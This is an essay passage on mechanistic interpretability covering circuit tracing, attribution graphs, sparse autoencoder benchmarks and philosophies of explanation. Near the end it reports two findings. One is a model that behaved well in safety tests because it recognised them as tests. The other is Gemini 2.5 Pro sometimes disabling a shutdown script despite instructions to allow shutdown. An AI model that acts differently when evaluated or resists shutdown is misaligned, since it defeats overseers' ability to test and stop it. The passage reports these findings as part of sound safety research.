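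A better test is whether the original network and the local replacement respond alike when someone changes a feature. The influence of one feature on another, as shown in the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original network. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs of features in the same order.) One layer after a change, the original and the local replacement had moved in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

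Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they believe even these show only a small part of what Haiku does. Ameisen and colleagues describe one failure in detail. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

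### Circuit tracing as a tool

In Knuuttila's terms, an attribution graph is a model built to answer one question, namely which features led the network to this token on this prompt. Holding attention fixed helps to answer it, because the influences on a feature then add up, but it also prevents the graph from answering other questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B. The graph traced this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it could not explain how Haiku identified the correct date, because that part of the computation took place in the attention.

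Notation also affects what people can learn. Ameisen and colleagues asked a network to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But it also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer, which may be part of how the network really works.

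Interpretability researchers can manipulate the networks they study as well as their models of them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free software package for doing this with language models whose weights are public. A user computes a graph, explores and labels it in a browser, and then sets features to any value to see how the network's output changes. She can repeat the experiment on an identical network as often as she likes.

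The justification comes from several sources, as Knuuttila would expect. The transcoder has to reproduce the output of every layer, not just the final answer. The error nodes show how much of a computation the model leaves out. Researchers can test particular arrows by changing the original network, and other studies sometimes find the same mechanism with different methods.

Addition illustrates the last two. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, some features compute the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the sum at around 92. Together they produce 95. Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar rules of thumb by studying neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which is still about the right size but ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. If the same pattern held, suppressing the 9 would have given 92, because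 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for two separate routes than for any exact account of how they combine.

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The technique for changing features holds part of the network fixed, and results within that part automatically agree with the graph. The researchers also usually tried their changes over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the network's final output, where the technique cannot guarantee agreement with the graph.

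### What someone with a graph understands

A person with the Dallas graph can answer what-if questions that she could not answer from Haiku's output alone, such as what Haiku would say if its Texas features were replaced with California ones. Her understanding is also deeper than that of someone who has only a LIME surrogate, because she knows some of the steps between the prompt and the answer.

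Her range is narrow, though. A different prompt needs a new graph, which may contain different features for what looks like the same idea. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. She may also find it hard to tell a gap in the tool from a fact about the network. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half the rhyming poems they examined, Haiku activated features for a line's final word before it began the line, as if planning ahead. In the other half, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder failed to capture the planning.

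Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they misread several arithmetic features when they saw only ordinary texts that activated them. For example, they took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5. They noticed because they could check every two-digit addition, but nobody can check every request that Haiku might refuse.

The limit may be partly due to the network itself. If Freeborn is right that many networks rely on collections of local rules, then a true explanation of how Haiku adds would be long rather than short and general. According to the published summary of Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be enough to be helpful if other techniques fill the gaps. But if an explanation needs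 five concepts and researchers have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, they will find all five only 59 percent of the time.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even complete access to a network may not single out one explanation. A tiny network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) shows why. XOR is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let $s$ be the number of inputs that are on, and let the network have two internal units:

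$$h_1 = s, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2s-1), \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 - 2h_2.$$

| Inputs on | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One researcher counts $h_1$ as active at 1 or above and $h_2$ as active only at 3. She concludes that $h_1$ means "at least one input is on", that $h_2$ means "both are on", and that the output is on when the first is true and the second is not. Her colleague counts $h_1$ as active only at 2 and $h_2$ as active at 1 or above, so he swaps the two meanings. Both explanations fit every row.

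We can test the two readings by turning one input on and setting $h_2$ to 3 by hand. If her reading is right, $h_2$ now signals that both inputs are on, so the output should switch off. If his is right, $h_2$ signals the same thing as before, so the output should stay on. The network gives 3 − 6 = −3, which is off, so her reading is better.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests always leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two internal layers of three neurons each to compute XOR and enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

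They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR from simpler logical steps and looking for neurons that might carry out those steps. They tested assignments of steps to neurons with interventions like the one on $h_2$ and kept only those with perfect scores. This still left 159 assignments, which included both ways of computing XOR.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one assignment that passed the intervention tests. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate the circuits of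 a large language model, so it is unknown how serious the problem is in such models.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. A network can do the same calculation in two places, just as Haiku reaches "Austin" by two routes, and then both descriptions are true. But this doesn't resolve conflicts between incompatible readings of the same neurons. Duplicate circuits also matter in practice, because a developer who disables one may see no change in the network's behavior.

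### Comparisons with simpler methods

If features are useful, people should be able to use them to detect a concept in a text or to *steer* a network, which means changing its activations so that its output moves toward or away from a given concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features with simpler methods for both tasks, on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model. The 500 concepts for each test came from existing lists of feature labels.

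One of the simpler methods is *difference-in-means*. A researcher averages a network's activations over texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and subtracts the average over texts that do not. She can then measure how far a new text's activations point in the resulting direction, or add the direction to the activations to steer the network.

Another language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0. A network that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning (further training). Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive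 at either task.

Jørgensen and Hansen think these results were partly due to the labels. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of relying on descriptions written by a language model. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train language models to follow instructions. Their result suggests that poor labels had hidden how useful some features were as tools.

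A more basic question is whether autoencoders find a network's own features at all. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. This is possible because directions that don't match the features can still reconstruct the data. In the example with two units and three concepts, the directions right, left, up and down can reconstruct any activations perfectly, but only "right" matches a concept.

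Korznikov and colleagues then fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and compared them with fully trained ones on real networks.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the network's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is a warning for circuit tracing too, because changing a network's behavior as intended does not prove that someone has found the units it computes with. Transcoders differ from autoencoders, and Ameisen and colleagues showed that their transcoders gave better results than raw neurons, but they did not compare them with partly random transcoders. Repeating the Sacramento swap with a partly random transcoder would be a good test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) found that autoencoders can work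 well even when their features are not reproducible.

### Real mechanisms or useful tools

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the realist view that a network which has learned to generalize contains a real structure that produces its behavior, and that a good explanation uncovers this structure. The paper distinguishes *behavioral faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires it to follow the same steps. "Multiply the hours by the wage" is behaviorally faithful to the payroll network but not explanatorily faithful, because the network gets the product by squaring sums and differences.

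They define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could turn out false. They grant that the project also depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

They measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely an explanation's activations match the network's at each layer. This measure is too weak by itself. Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model matches the network perfectly on its prompt because of the error nodes, but it can still respond differently from the network when someone changes a feature. Whether an explanation is adequate must therefore depend mostly on the requirement of a causal chain.

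Two teams had explained how the same network did the same algorithmic task, but their mechanisms were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) would choose between such explanations by comparing qualities that tend to indicate truth, such as simplicity, accuracy on new data, the number of separate observations they tie together and usefulness in a practical task. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, because it didn't single one out in their experiments. They mention the pragmatic alternative, which accepts several explanations if all of them help people predict and control the network.

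Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a more pragmatic approach in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now tests its work on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) uses the example of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behavior had fallen to zero, but largely because the model recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

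The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuild activations, and concluded that they had learned little from this about what autoencoders are good for. They still recommend autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. They advise collecting examples and using a simpler method when researchers can already name the concept.

The researchers don't always need to examine a model's internals to investigate its behavior. In another of their tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its tasks came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

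A commenter on the essay objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that researchers who demand early results may miss similar discoveries. The team concedes this might be true. They want some researchers to continue with basic science but think too many already prefer it.

The steering example also shows that a pragmatist can't ignore mechanisms entirely. The 8 percent figure is informative only if the researchers removed Claude's recognition of tests without also making it more reckless in general. This is Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect the result only through the intended cause. Comparing the result with the effect of a random direction of the same size would help to check this, but the researchers would still need to know something true about what their direction changes, though not how the rest of the network works.

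Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that how much physicists need to know about a network's workings depends on what they use it for. They regard interpretability as a design choice, which scientists make after deciding what the model is for and what they might later want to change. A physicist who trains a network to speed up a trusted simulation can leave its workings obscure, provided she checks its outputs against the simulation and knows where it stops being accurate. If she wants to announce a discovery based on a network's result, she has to understand how the network reached it and connect this with established physics.
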